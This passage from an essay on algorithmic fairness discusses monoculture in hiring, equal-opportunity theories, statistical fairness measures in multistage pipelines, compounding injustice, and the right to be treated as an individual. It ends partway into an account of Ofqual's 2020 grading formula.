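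But Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone could build such an ensemble in practice. To average the opinions of many hiring managers, a company would have to ask all of them about every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. Combining programs is easier but still expensive. If one firm uses a personality test and another looks at social media, a central developer may not find it worthwhile to collect both kinds of data. Without ensembles, the defence has to rely on ordinary monocultures, which did worse in the simulations.

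For language models, accuracy may matter more than variety, because a less accurate model can add variety and still make hiring worse. Kim and colleagues compared their simulated firms' hires with human ratings of the applicants. The firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model and best when each used one of the latest models from five companies, even though these models agreed with each other more than a random selection did.

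### Trying unknown candidates

Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture may be that employers learn too little about unfamiliar candidates. Suppose employers recruit from whichever of two colleges has the better record so far. If the first few graduates hired from the better college happen to do badly, employers will stop hiring there and never discover their mistake, even though each is making the choice that looks best on the evidence.

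If all employers share one record, a single unlucky start is enough to make everyone abandon the better college. If three groups of employers keep separate records, all three need unlucky starts for that to happen. If each group has a 10% chance of an unlucky start, and their luck is independent, the chance that all three have one is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Hedden and Raghavan prove a general version of this result for choices between two options over a long enough time. Under polyculture, employers collectively explore more without intending to, because they make different mistakes.

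Their measure of success is whether someone who could see all the records would identify the better option. In practice, companies might not share their records. One group of employers could know that the better college was good while the other two groups continued to avoid it. Polyculture would have produced the knowledge, but a graduate of that college might still struggle to get a job with most employers.

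Hiring for a fixed number of jobs differs from choosing a college to recruit from, because firms can't all hire the same favourite and some must try people further down the list. To test whether this was enough exploration, Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, with every firm choosing whoever looked best at the time. Over the whole period, firms still hired better people under polyculture than with an ordinary shared algorithm, and an outside observer ended up with a more accurate idea of who was good. Firms using an ensemble hired the best people, and their hiring produced about as much knowledge as polyculture. The simulation assumed that every firm learned how well its competitors' employees performed, which firms seldom do.

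A shared algorithm could also explore on purpose by giving a scoring bonus to candidates whose quality is uncertain, as the résumé screener in *Hiring as Exploration* did. But the employer running the experiment has to hire someone who currently looks worse, while later employers receive much of the benefit. Hedden and Raghavan note that companies such as Google, Netflix and LinkedIn already experiment with what they show users, so this problem does not always prevent exploration. They also point out that a little variety in employers' tastes can produce enough exploration without anyone planning it.

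### When there is no fixed number of places

The defence is strongest for jobs, where one person's rejection creates an opening for someone else. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to college places. They also extend it to loans, arguing that lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend. The extension to loans seems less certain, because a bank that finds more reliable borrowers can often raise more money.

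They accept that the argument fails where nothing limits the number of winners or prevents one person from winning repeatedly. If every film festival used the same ranking, the same actor could win every award, whereas different rankings would spread the awards among more people. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

Fraud flags and eligibility checks are more important examples. Suppose 1,000 honest people each apply to three banks for an account, and each bank's fraud check wrongly rejects 10% of them. Each bank makes 100 mistakes, whether or not the banks share a program. If the mistakes are independent, all three banks reject about one person. If the banks share a program and give it the same information, all three reject the same 100 people. Sharing the program therefore leaves about 99 more people without an account, and nobody else gets an account as a result.

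The same reasoning applies to welfare benefits that the law promises to everyone who qualifies. When the Australian fraud program misjudged a seasonal worker, her benefit did not go to a more deserving claimant. If several agencies relied on the same calculation, she could lose one benefit after another while fewer people received support.

Competition is also less likely to help in these cases. A firm has a reason to look for good workers whom its rivals' algorithm has missed, but a benefits office doesn't compete for claimants. A bank may find it cheaper to refuse a doubtful customer than to investigate whether a shared fraud flag is wrong.

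## What does equal opportunity require of a chain of decisions?

An applicant who applies to ten firms needs only one of them to accept her, but to be accepted by any firm she has to pass every stage of its selection. A firm looking for a programmer might run all the résumés through a screening program, send a coding test to the people the program recommends, and interview those who pass. This is a decision pipeline, a chain of decisions in which each stage considers only the people who passed the previous one. In a sense it starts years before anyone applies, because schools and universities influence who can program. Almost everyone favours equal opportunity, but people disagree about which part of this chain has to be equal.

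### Four theories and one pipeline

The simplest theory concerns only how the firm hires. Anyone may apply, and the most qualified applicant gets the job. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* calls this formal equality of opportunity. (The current version calls it meritocratic and uses "formal" for weaker ideas, such as the absence of legal barriers.) A firm violates it by hiring the manager's nephew over a better programmer, or by rejecting people over Docker if Docker has nothing to do with ability. But the firm can satisfy it even if everyone who passes the coding test went to an expensive school, as long as they are the best programmers.

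An open contest that tests a relevant quality may not be enough for equal opportunity. The philosopher Bernard Williams showed why in 1962. He imagined a society that gives great prestige to its warriors, who have always come from rich families. Reformers open the position to anyone who wins a contest of physical strength, but the rich keep winning because everyone else is undernourished. Strength is relevant to fighting, but most people never had a realistic chance of winning.

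John Rawls's fair equality of opportunity addresses this with a second condition, that people with the same talent and willingness to use it should have equal prospects "regardless of their social class of origin". If two children are equally talented and motivated, but only the richer one's school teaches programming, the pipeline fails Rawls's test however well the firm runs its own stages. The firm can do little about that, so most of the burden falls on governments. The encyclopedia also describes a tension in Rawls's idea, which is that class affects how far people develop their talents and how hard they try, so an employer who rewards developed talent is partly rewarding class.

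Luck egalitarians go further, because nobody chooses their natural talents either. According to Roemer and Trannoy's *Equality of Opportunity*, opportunities are equal when policies compensate people for disadvantageous circumstances, so that outcomes depend only on what people can be held responsible for. The economist John Roemer proposed applying this by dividing people into types according to their circumstances and measuring each person's effort by their rank within their type.

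Suppose applicants whose schools taught programming average 80 points on the firm's coding test, and the others average 60. Tom, from the first type, scores 75, in the bottom half of his type. Maria, from the second, scores 72, in the top tenth of hers. Tom has the stronger claim under the first theory, but Maria does under Roemer's. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) has a similar example in which an employer ranks applicants' years of education only against others of the same sex, so a man can end up in a worse job than a woman with about as much schooling.

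Roemer's method gives the employer a separate list of candidates for each type. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) calls comparing people across these lists an "apples and oranges" problem, because the theory doesn't provide a complete ranking of all candidates. The method also seems better suited to allocating places on a training course than to filling a job where someone has to write working code from the start.

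The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin objects to having only one way to succeed, which equal preparation can't fix. If the warrior society sent every child to the same military academy from birth, the contest would be as fair as possible, but a child who would have been an excellent scribe would still have no way to succeed. Fishkin uses the term "bottleneck" for a narrow point, such as a test or credential, that people must pass through to reach many opportunities. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar et al., 2023) explains that he judges a bottleneck by its severity and its legitimacy. Severity depends on how many people and opportunities the bottleneck affects and how strictly it controls them, since passing a test can be required or only weakly preferred. Legitimacy is how well the bottleneck's users can justify it.

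If one firm requires applicants to pass a coding test, the test is a strict bottleneck but not a very severe one, because applicants can go elsewhere. If every firm requires the same test, the bottleneck becomes severe, even though the test's questions and accuracy haven't changed. Fishkin's theory is therefore the only one of the four in which the programmer's alternatives matter as much as the firm's decision.

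### A statistical measure with the same name

Computer scientists use "equality of opportunity" for something much narrower. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro introduced this measure in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It requires that qualified people have the same chance of acceptance whichever group they belong to:

P(accepted | qualified, group A) = P(accepted | qualified, group B)

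If 50 applicants from group A and 10 from group B are qualified, a firm that accepts 40 of the 50 and 8 of the 10 satisfies equal opportunity, because it accepts 80% of the qualified applicants in each group.

The measure takes as given who is qualified. If group B has only ten qualified applicants because its schools are bad, the firm still passes. Researchers disagree about which philosophical theory this resembles. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* connects Rawls with equalized odds, a stricter version that also requires unqualified people from each group to have the same chance of acceptance. Jain and colleagues class equalized odds as a formal view of equal opportunity, which seems the better reading for hiring because Rawls cared about how people become qualified. The measure also compares group averages, so a firm can satisfy it and still reject the same qualified individual every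 time.

Calibration is a different measure, and the one that the makers of COMPAS relied on. A score is calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to be qualified (or to reoffend), whichever group they belong to. Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and the screening program gives each a high or a low score:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 50 people, 40 of them qualified | 20 people, 16 of them qualified |
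| Low score | 50 people, 10 of them qualified | 80 people, 16 of them qualified |
| Qualified people who get a high score | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The score is calibrated, because 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers are qualified in both groups. But if the firm accepts only high scorers, a qualified person has an 80% chance of being accepted in group A and a 50% chance in group B. To raise the chance in group B to 80%, the firm would have to accept about 48 of that group's low scorers at random, adding about ten qualified people and 38 unqualified ones. Then 80% of the people accepted from group A would be qualified, but only 38% of those accepted from group B.

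As in the dispute over COMPAS, the measures conflict because they compare different people. When a larger share of one group is qualified and the scores are imperfect, a larger share of that group's qualified members will tend to have high scores. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a general version in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A calibrated score can't have the same average for both groups' qualified members and also the same average for both groups' unqualified members, unless prediction is perfect or the same share of each group is qualified.

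Calibration alone is weak protection. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) points out that deliberately ignoring useful information can make a score look calibrated, and compares this to redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. A lender could score every resident of a poor district at the district's average repayment rate. The scores would be accurate on average, but the lender would turn away reliable borrowers it could easily have identified from their incomes.

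### How fair tests can make an unfair pipeline

Suppose the firm gives two tests, and in each group 80% of the qualified people would pass any given test. In group A, the same people fail both tests, perhaps because their slow internet connections ruin every online exam. In group B, people fail because they have a bad day, so failures on the two tests are independent.

| Of 100 qualified people | Pass the first test | Would pass the second | Pass both | Pass at least one |
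|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Group B | 80 | 80 | 64 | 96 |

Each test treats the groups equally, but a qualified person from group A has an 80% chance of getting through the pipeline and one from group B has 64%. If the tests belonged to two different firms and an applicant needed to pass only one, group B would do better instead, with 96% against 80%. Failures that fall on the same people therefore help a group in a chain of tests and hurt it when the tests are alternatives, as in the earlier examples of monoculture. (They are no help to the 20 people in group A, who fail everything.)

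The problem disappears if the firm checks the second test only on people who passed the first. All 80 from group A pass the second test, but only 64 of the 80 from group B do, so the inequality is easy to see. Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019) prove in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* that if each stage is fair among the people who reach it, the whole selection is fair. A company that sells the second test is likely to check it on a general sample instead, because the company doesn't know which other stages its customers use.

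Even checking that each stage is fair to the people who reach it isn't enough if the stages define "qualified" differently. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, describe applicants who could do the job but never got advice on writing a résumé. Suppose 100 people in each group could do the job, but only 90 of them in group A and 60 in group B have good résumés. A screener that passes every good résumé and no others is fair by its own standard, but it passes 90% of the people in group A who could do the job and only 60% of those in group B. Bower and colleagues note that a single organization could judge every stage by the final goal, but that this is harder when different organizations run the stages.

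Small disparities also multiply. The four-fifths rule, which regulators use to test for adverse impact, tolerates an impact ratio of 0.85, meaning that one group's pass rate is 85% of another's. Suppose 1,000 people from each group enter a pipeline with three stages. At every stage, 50% of the first group passes and 42.5% of the second:

| | Start | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
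|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| Second group | 1,000 | 425 | 181 | 77 |
| Overall impact ratio | | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

Each stage passes the test comfortably, but the whole pipeline fails it by a wide margin. An employer who buys each stage from a different company could receive three favorable audits and still have a pipeline that fails.

The same multiplication lets one stage offset another. Bower and colleagues imagine 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, equally likely to be qualified, competing for 20 interviews and two jobs. If the firm triples minority applicants' relative chance of an interview, they get 5 interviews and an average of 0.5 jobs. If it instead triples their relative chance of being hired after an interview, they get 2 interviews but still average 0.5 jobs. If the firm gives them the extra interviews but then favors majority applicants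 in hiring, their average can fall back to 0.2 jobs, the same as with equal chances at both stages. Later corrections have limits, though, because a firm that interviews only one minority applicant can't hire two.

### When one decision interferes with another

Some pipelines are unfair in ways that pass rates don't show. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) study combinations of algorithms that are each fair in isolation. They mainly use individual fairness, a standard that requires people who are similar for the purposes of a task to have similar chances.

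Their main example is online advertising, which often determines who hears about a job. Suppose two equally good programmers visit a website with room for one advertisement, and one has just had a baby. An employer bids for each programmer half the time. A shop selling household goods always outbids the employer when it bids, and it bids for the new mother 80% of the time and for the other programmer 20%. The mother sees the job advertisement 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.5), and the other programmer sees it 40% of the time. The employer treats them identically, and the shop has an ordinary commercial reason for preferring parents.

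If the employer notices that too few women see the advertisement, it may raise its bids for all women. This mostly reaches women without young children, because the shop still outbids the employer for mothers. Men and women can then see the advertisement at equal rates while mothers remain excluded, and the employer may not know who is a parent. Dwork and Ilvento suggest that the website randomly choose which advertiser may bid for each visitor, which restores fairness but leaves more advertising spaces empty.

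Group measures can also produce false alarms. In another of their examples, every qualified member of one group has a 75% chance of acceptance. In a second group, half the qualified members are certain of acceptance and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. If everyone applies twice, about 94% of the first group and 87.5% of the second are accepted at least once. The groups' rates are no longer equal, a violation that Dwork and Ilvento treat as a technicality. No two people's chances have moved further apart, and the worst-off people's chances have risen from 50% to 75%.

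Unfairness can be much worse when a later decision depends on who else got through. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, consider a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Suppose two equally good people have the same chance of being hired, but the company always puts one in a team with a star and the other in a team of beginners. If hired, the first will never be promoted and the second always will be, even though the hiring and the promotion rule are each fair on their own. Dwork and colleagues show that the unfairness can be arbitrarily large even with two stages, and that simple audits miss it. They conclude that whoever designs the first stage has to take some account of the later ones, but need not fix the whole pipeline in advance.

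### The price of repairing a pipeline

An employer usually can't redesign its tests overnight, but it can change what happens to people who pass or fail them. Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022), in *Multi Stage Screening*, study how to do this so that qualified people from every group have the same chance of reaching an expensive final interview. In their simplest example, all qualified people from group A pass a test, but only 80% of those from group B do. Half of the unqualified people in both groups pass. With 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants in each group, the firm has these options:

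| Whom the firm interviews | Qualified from A | Qualified from B | Qualified share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who passes | 100 | 80 | 64.3% |
| 80% of A's passers and all of B's | 80 | 80 | 64.0% |
| A's passers and everyone from B | 100 | 100 | 57.1% |

Of the fair options, the second is best for a firm that wants to waste as few interviews as possible, and the firm loses almost nothing by that measure. But it achieves equality by turning away 20 qualified people from group A at random, without interviewing any additional qualified people from group B. The third option helps group B but requires 70 more interviews than the firm would otherwise hold.

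Both options use different rules for different groups, which American law restricts. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to alter the results of employment tests, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. In this example, the only rule that ignores group membership and still gives qualified people equal chances is one that also ignores the test. Blum and colleagues found that in some longer pipelines, too, a fair group-blind rule has to bypass every test. They also found that when a firm cares about losing good applicants as well as about wasted interviews, the best way to use one test can depend on all the others, so the company that sells a test can't settle the fair way to use it alone. (Their model assumes that the firm knows how often each group passes each test, and that the number of positions isn't the main constraint.)

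A test can be less reliable for one group than for another. Cohen, Lipton and Mansour (2019), in *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness*, prove that an employer must then give up at least one of three things: the same number of tests for everyone, the same decision rule for everyone, or the same outcomes in both groups. Giving the less reliably measured group extra tests may be better than lowering its threshold, since the tests produce more information about each person.

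Emelianov and colleagues measured how much precision a selection process loses when it must be fair at every stage rather than only at the end. Precision is the share of selected people who turn out to be good. In simulations on three standard datasets, selection that had to be fair only at the end was up to 1.6 times as precise as selection that had to be fair at every stage. The loss was generally smaller when the firm could see group membership from the start. But selections that were fair only at the end could be very unfair at the earlier stage. This matters if reaching an interview has value in itself, which was part of Creel's dispute with Hedden and Raghavan.

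Many employers try to make a hiring pipeline fairer by balancing the shortlist. The best-known example is the Rooney Rule, under which American football teams must interview minority candidates for senior coaching jobs. *Why the Rooney Rule Fumbles* models two groups of equally good candidates whose résumés are more informative for one group than for the other. If a firm could interview everyone, it would hire equally from both groups. When it can interview only a few, interviewing the same number from each group does not lead to equal hiring, even though the firm has no prejudice.

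*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) recommends making the algorithm less similar to the manager who decides next. If both use the same criteria, candidates whom the algorithm added only to balance the shortlist will probably be near the bottom of the manager's ranking too. An algorithm that selects for strengths the manager tends to miss gives the manager something new to consider.

Repairing a real pipeline requires finding the stage that causes the unfairness. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, describes seven stages from the employer's vacancy to the handover of a shortlist. An analyst translates the vacancy into keywords, a platform searches for matching profiles, and the analyst reviews the results. Nobody records why the analyst chose those keywords or removed people from the results, and the agency gets no feedback that would reveal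 discrimination in the final hires. An auditor who tested only the search platform could find no fault and miss a keyword that had excluded most older applicants.

Pipelines made of language models may be easier to inspect, because every intermediate step can leave a written record. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) builds one in which AI agents playing a technical lead, a fellow developer and a recruiter decide which candidates go on to three agents playing executives. It measures the gap between groups at the first stage separately from the gap among those who reach the second, which the example of the two tests showed to be necessary. It also examines whether the agents ask for more investigation of some candidates than of others, a burden that wouldn't show in the final decisions.

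### Disadvantage from before the first stage

Every measure so far starts with the people who apply and the facts about them. Deborah Hellman, who wrote about arbitrariness with Creel, distinguishes two ways earlier injustice can affect data about applicants in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020). Injustice sometimes makes data inaccurate, as when sexist managers give good female employees poor reviews. Better data would fix this. But accurate data can also record the results of injustice. In her example, a woman called Aliyah lacks the skills employers want because the state distributed money unjustly and her school was bad, so a coding test that gives her a low score is correct.

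Hellman argues that an employer who rejects Aliyah for her poor skills compounds the injustice. For this to be true, the employer's decision must worsen the harm of the original wrong, and the employer must treat that wrong or its immediate effects as a reason for the decision. A clearer case is a life insurer that charges a woman more because she is a victim of domestic abuse, which raises her risk of dying, so that the abuse also costs her money.

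Hellman argues that compounding an injustice is a reason against a decision, but one that other reasons can outweigh. A hospital may reject a surgeon who can't operate, whatever her school was like. But an employer chooses its criteria and how to weight them, so it can't dismiss the effects of bad schools as someone else's concern. A larger dataset doesn't necessarily help either. If a lender replaces income with credit history because past employment discrimination affected income, it may still be relying on an effect of that discrimination.

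The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson shares her concern about accurate predictions but explains it differently. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), he argues that inequality does special damage when it follows a visible trait such as race. Employers start to use the trait as a clue to people's skills, and people who expect rejection invest less in their skills, which makes the clue more accurate. Because disadvantaged people often live near each other and share social networks, one person's failure also reduces other people's chances.

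Even an employer who knew exactly who would perform best would tend to reproduce this pattern, because past disadvantage affects how well people perform. Imperfect algorithms make the pattern worse. Future top performers from a disadvantaged group tend to have less in common with past top performers, so an algorithm that picks the candidates it rates most likely to succeed will miss more of them. Eidelson's objection is therefore mainly about future effects on society, and it would be just as strong if the pattern had arisen without wrongdoing.

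He doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. Suppose an employer rejects a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa because of a generalization about Black applicants that is true only because of American racism. She has suffered little of that racism, so the employer has hardly compounded an injustice against her, but the decision seems just as troubling. Hellman accepts that her principle also doesn't cover a minimum height for prison guards that excludes more women than men, because no injustice made women shorter.

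Eidelson's view also has a drawback, because it gives the rejected person no complaint of her own. If Aliyah belongs to a group that the pattern disadvantages, hiring her would help to break it. If she doesn't, his argument doesn't help her, even though her school was just as bad. Hellman agrees that patterns of inequality are harmful, but maintains that they don't fully explain what is troubling about such predictions. The two accounts seem compatible, and a policy can consider both. An advantage of Eidelson's is that researchers can test its main premise. He says, for example, that if a bank relaxed its rules to lend to more Black applicants and many of them then lost their homes, the change could make the pattern worse.

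The statistical measure of equal opportunity reflects neither argument. Aliyah is not qualified, so rejecting her does not change a firm's score on that measure.

### Judging the whole structure

Jain and colleagues, who include Creel, want to judge the whole structure of opportunities instead of one decision at a time. They call their goal algorithmic pluralism, meaning that no set of algorithms severely limits people's access to opportunity. Like Fishkin, they give severity priority over legitimacy, so they consider a well-justified test that controls entry to a whole profession more urgent than a baseless test that one small firm uses. They cite a finding that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 use the same résumé-screening service.

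Pluralism could mean that algorithms differ in their components or criteria, that the procedures around them differ, or that many organizations make the decisions. Jain and colleagues think that all of these are only means of giving people with different skills, identities and histories a variety of chances to reach something they value. They imagine a very rich society in which a single algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and free choice of work, and changes every year so that a different 1% miss out. This society has one decision-maker and one criterion, but it has the kind of pluralism they consider necessary.

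Judging by results avoids the mistake of counting vendors, since models from different developers can still favour the same people, as Bone and colleagues found. But it makes pluralism hard to verify, because someone would have to follow the same people through many firms' pipelines, and federal data can't be used for that. Checking whether algorithms use different criteria is no easier, because researchers often can't tell which criteria a complex model relied on. Severity is also qualitative, and the theory has no formula for deciding when five routes into programming are enough, or whether two of them are the same route under different names.

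Giving severity priority is also contestable. The exams surgeons must pass are about as strict as a bottleneck can be, and patients would object to an easier alternative exam. Fishkin's approach is more plausible here if it means more chances to retake the exam or more ways to prepare for it, with the same standard for passing. The case for alternatives is much stronger when the bottleneck is a résumé screener that nobody has shown to predict performance, because employers would lose little by using them.

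More routes into programming don't create more programming jobs, as Hedden and Raghavan would point out, so each person who gets in by a new route may displace someone who used an old one. Fishkin can answer this objection because, in his full theory, a society should also value more kinds of work and make its best positions less competitive. Jain and colleagues leave this part out of algorithmic pluralism because the choice of an algorithm rarely determines which jobs exist or how well they pay.

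## Does a uniform rule fail to treat people as individuals?

Even when an applicant has several routes into programming, each one can have a rule written by people who never imagined a case like hers. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be general, but that on some matters no general statement is right in every case. When a law fits a case badly, he thought, the judge should decide as the lawmaker would have done if he had known about the case. Aristotle called this correction equity, and compared it to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of a stone.

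Equity in this sense lets a judge depart from the law's wording only to serve its purpose, so it is narrower than freedom to decide each case as one likes. The assessor who recorded that an amputee had no foot problems followed the form's wording, but equity would have required the assessor to consider why the form included a question about feet.

Officials with discretion may still end up applying crude rules of their own. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect make policy, because their many small decisions determine what the public receives. They need discretion because the situations they handle are too complicated to reduce to instructions. But they have too many cases and too little time, so they sort people into rough types and ration their attention.

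The political theorist Bernardo Zacka worked as a receptionist at an American antipoverty agency and drew on the experience in *When the State Meets the Street* (2017). He argues that frontline staff have to balance efficiency, fairness, responsiveness and respect, and that rules cannot settle in advance how to do so. Under pressure, staff tend to take a narrow view of their role. Some become indifferent, some care only about helping the person in front of them, and others mainly look for cheats. Discretion is therefore easier to defend in an office that gives its staff the time and support to use it well.

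Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, identifies what he calls individual justice as an ideal behind many arguments for human discretion. It requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalizing from them. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this ideal. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, writes that European data protection law embraced a right to have a human decide, but that no jurisdiction has defined this right precisely.

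*Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) draws another argument for human judgment from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who thought that people can always begin something new and that judging a particular case well involves imagining how others would see it. The article contrasts algorithms with encounters in which people exchange views as equals. Claimants at a welfare office seldom have such encounters with officials, and the article accepts that unequal power often makes them impossible.

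### What does "as an individual" mean?

On the simplest reading, decision-makers treat someone as an individual if they use all the relevant evidence about her. Eidelson calls this the thin sense and points out that it applies to dogs too. A city that gives every dog a safety test treats dogs more individually than a city that bans certain breeds.

If treating people as individuals means using detailed information about them, algorithms can do it well. COMPAS uses up to 137 facts about a defendant, and Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, notes that statistical tools can tailor a sentence more finely than broad legal categories do. If people still feel that such a tool ignores them as individuals, they must want something other than for it to use more data.

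*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) explains that more data about a person can also make a prediction less certain. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records and makes predictions about a patient from past patients who match her exactly. Three yes-or-no facts divide the records into 8 types of patient, with an average of 1,250 records each. Ten facts produce 1,024 types, with about ten records each. With 14 facts, there are more types than records, so the hospital will have no match for many patients.

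Eidelson thinks that treating people as individuals can also mean respecting them as individuals. People are individuals in a way that dogs are not, because they partly shape their own lives through their choices. On his account, respecting someone as an individual means giving reasonable weight to evidence of those choices, if it is relevant and reasonably available, and leaving room for them to choose differently in future. He gives the example of an employer who rejects someone with a criminal record despite obvious evidence that the applicant has turned his life around.

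This doesn't rule out statistics. Eidelson's *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) argued that respect is compatible with generalizing, and his later article adds that respect never requires anyone to ignore true and relevant facts. A screening program that rejects the programmer over Docker without considering anything else fails his test. One that also credits her for software she wrote in her spare time might pass, even though it applies the same formula to everyone. It is hard to decide what information counts as reasonably available, since an employer with 5,000 applicants can say that nobody has time to read everything.

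Jorgensen offers a third reading, which she limits to criminal law. She thinks the right to be treated as an individual is really a claim to a fair share of the law's benefits and burdens. Other people's crimes don't justify imposing extra costs on someone who happens to resemble them. The state may therefore use a fact to predict crime only if it meets three conditions:

- People can deliberately control the fact.
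- The state is open about using it, so that people can avoid it or campaign against its use.
- Any extra burden that people can't avoid is outweighed by benefits to the same people.

Having attended a bad school or living in a high-crime neighbourhood fails the first condition. Patterns that a computer finds in large datasets tend to fail the second, because a fact that everyone thought harmless can start to count against people after they have acted.

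Criminals might avoid whatever facts the state publishes and carry on offending, but Jorgensen argues that this is a problem only if those facts have little to do with crime. Students who study for a law school admission test also become better at the reasoning law school requires. Similarly, people who avoid buying large amounts of ammonium nitrate fertilizer make it harder for themselves to build a bomb.

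Her conditions have a drawback, though. She reports that a formula based only on a defendant's date of birth and number of earlier convictions predicts reoffending at least as well as COMPAS. Nobody can control their date of birth, so a court that followed her conditions could not consider it, and would probably jail more low-risk older people or release more high-risk younger people.

Jorgensen's reading gives little support to unguided discretion. A published rule about people's conduct satisfies her conditions better than a judge's unexplained impression. She also objects to cash bail, even when a judge tailors the decision to the individual, because its worst burdens fall on people who can't pay.

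### Don't people generalize too?

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that sound generalizations are often as accurate as individual assessments, cost less, and lead to more uniform decisions. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) gives the example of pit bulls, which were 1% of American dogs but accounted for 20 of 28 recorded deaths from dog bites between 1983 and 1987. That makes a pit bull about 250 times as likely as another dog to kill someone, although almost no pit bull ever does.

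Schauer's more radical claim is that individual judgment consists of generalizations too. He writes that "all evidence is in the final analysis probabilistic" (quoted in lecture slides from Data Responsibly). A manager who says that a candidate seemed reliable in the interview is relying on how people with that manner behaved in the past. If Schauer is right, nobody can satisfy Binns's ideal of judging a case without generalizing from earlier ones, and the objection to algorithms can't simply be that they generalize.

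Part of the objection holds, because not all evidence depends on what the person did. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, imagines a concert where 99% of the audience got in without buying a ticket. If a court convicted everyone on that basis, it would be right 99% of the time, but someone who had bought a ticket would have gained nothing by being honest.

Geddes also compares two kinds of evidence about which company's car hit a pedestrian. In one case, a witness who is right 80% of the time says it was an Uber. In the other, there is no witness, but 80% of the ride-sharing cars in the area are Ubers. The probabilities are the same, as Schauer would point out. But if courts accepted market share as proof, Uber would pay for its rivals' accidents too, and the rivals would have less reason to drive safely. A witness's statement, by contrast, would probably have been different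 if another company's car had hit the pedestrian.

Schauer's reply also doesn't answer Aristotle. People who write a rule decide in advance which facts matter, whereas an official who meets the amputee can notice a fact that the form left out. The official also generalizes, but can draw on more generalizations than the form contains. Officials with this freedom can also make bad exceptions, and the Miami asylum judges show how widely officials' decisions can differ.

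### A right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan propose a legal right to be an exception to a data-driven rule. They model it on American death penalty law. Some states made the death penalty automatic for certain crimes until the Supreme Court ruled in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) that a sentence so serious requires considering the particular offender and offence.

Every data-driven rule has exceptions, and nobody can list them in advance, because anyone who could would correct the rule. For example, a program that uses only grades would rate a student as a weak candidate if she did badly at university, even if she has since done excellent work. Cen and Raghavan therefore argue that decision-makers should stop presuming that an accurate rule suits the person in front of them. In their view, decision-makers should be confident enough that this person is not an exception before using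 the rule to inflict serious harm.

How confident decision-makers need to be depends on the harm a decision could cause. Their confidence depends on how far the rule takes account of the person's circumstances and how much uncertainty remains, including uncertainty that no data can remove. Cen and Raghavan imagine a state that decides at birth whether to lock someone up for life as a future murderer. Even a rule that used every fact about the newborn couldn't justify this, because too much of what will determine the child's behaviour hasn't happened yet.

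A simple calculation shows how harm can set the standard. Suppose a court thinks that jailing a defendant who would have returned is nine times as bad as releasing one who won't. If the chance that he won't return is p, jailing him does less expected harm only if:

9 × (1 − p) < p

This means p must be above 90%. The court should also ask how reliable the estimate is. If equally accurate models split evenly on a defendant, as Cooper and colleagues found for some people in the COMPAS data, the court has little basis for such confidence.

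A person can use this right without proving a mistake. A jailed defendant can never prove that he would have returned to court, but he can argue that the court had too little evidence to rule it out. The right is therefore useful where an ordinary appeal on the facts is hopeless.

It conflicts with uniform treatment less than its name suggests, since a court could apply the same 90% threshold to everyone. It is also easier to apply to bail than to hiring. A court can release every defendant it is unsure about, but an employer with one vacancy can't hire every applicant who might be an exception.

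### Exam grades without exams

Two government failures show what can go wrong with uniform rules, and neither involved machine learning. The first began in March 2020, when Covid-19 led the British government to cancel that summer's exams. These included A-levels, which students in England usually take at 18 and universities use to select applicants. Ofqual, the exams regulator, described what replaced the exams in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

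Teachers estimated the grade each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. Their estimates were generous and would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were more generous than others, so equally good students could have received different grades. Ofqual used a formula mainly to remove this luck, and 89% of respondents to a public consultation agreed with its aims, according to Ofqual's *GCSE and A level consultation outcomes and autumn exam series proposals* (2020).

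The formula predicted how many of each grade a school should get in a subject:

prediction = past results + r × (expected results this year − expected results in past years)

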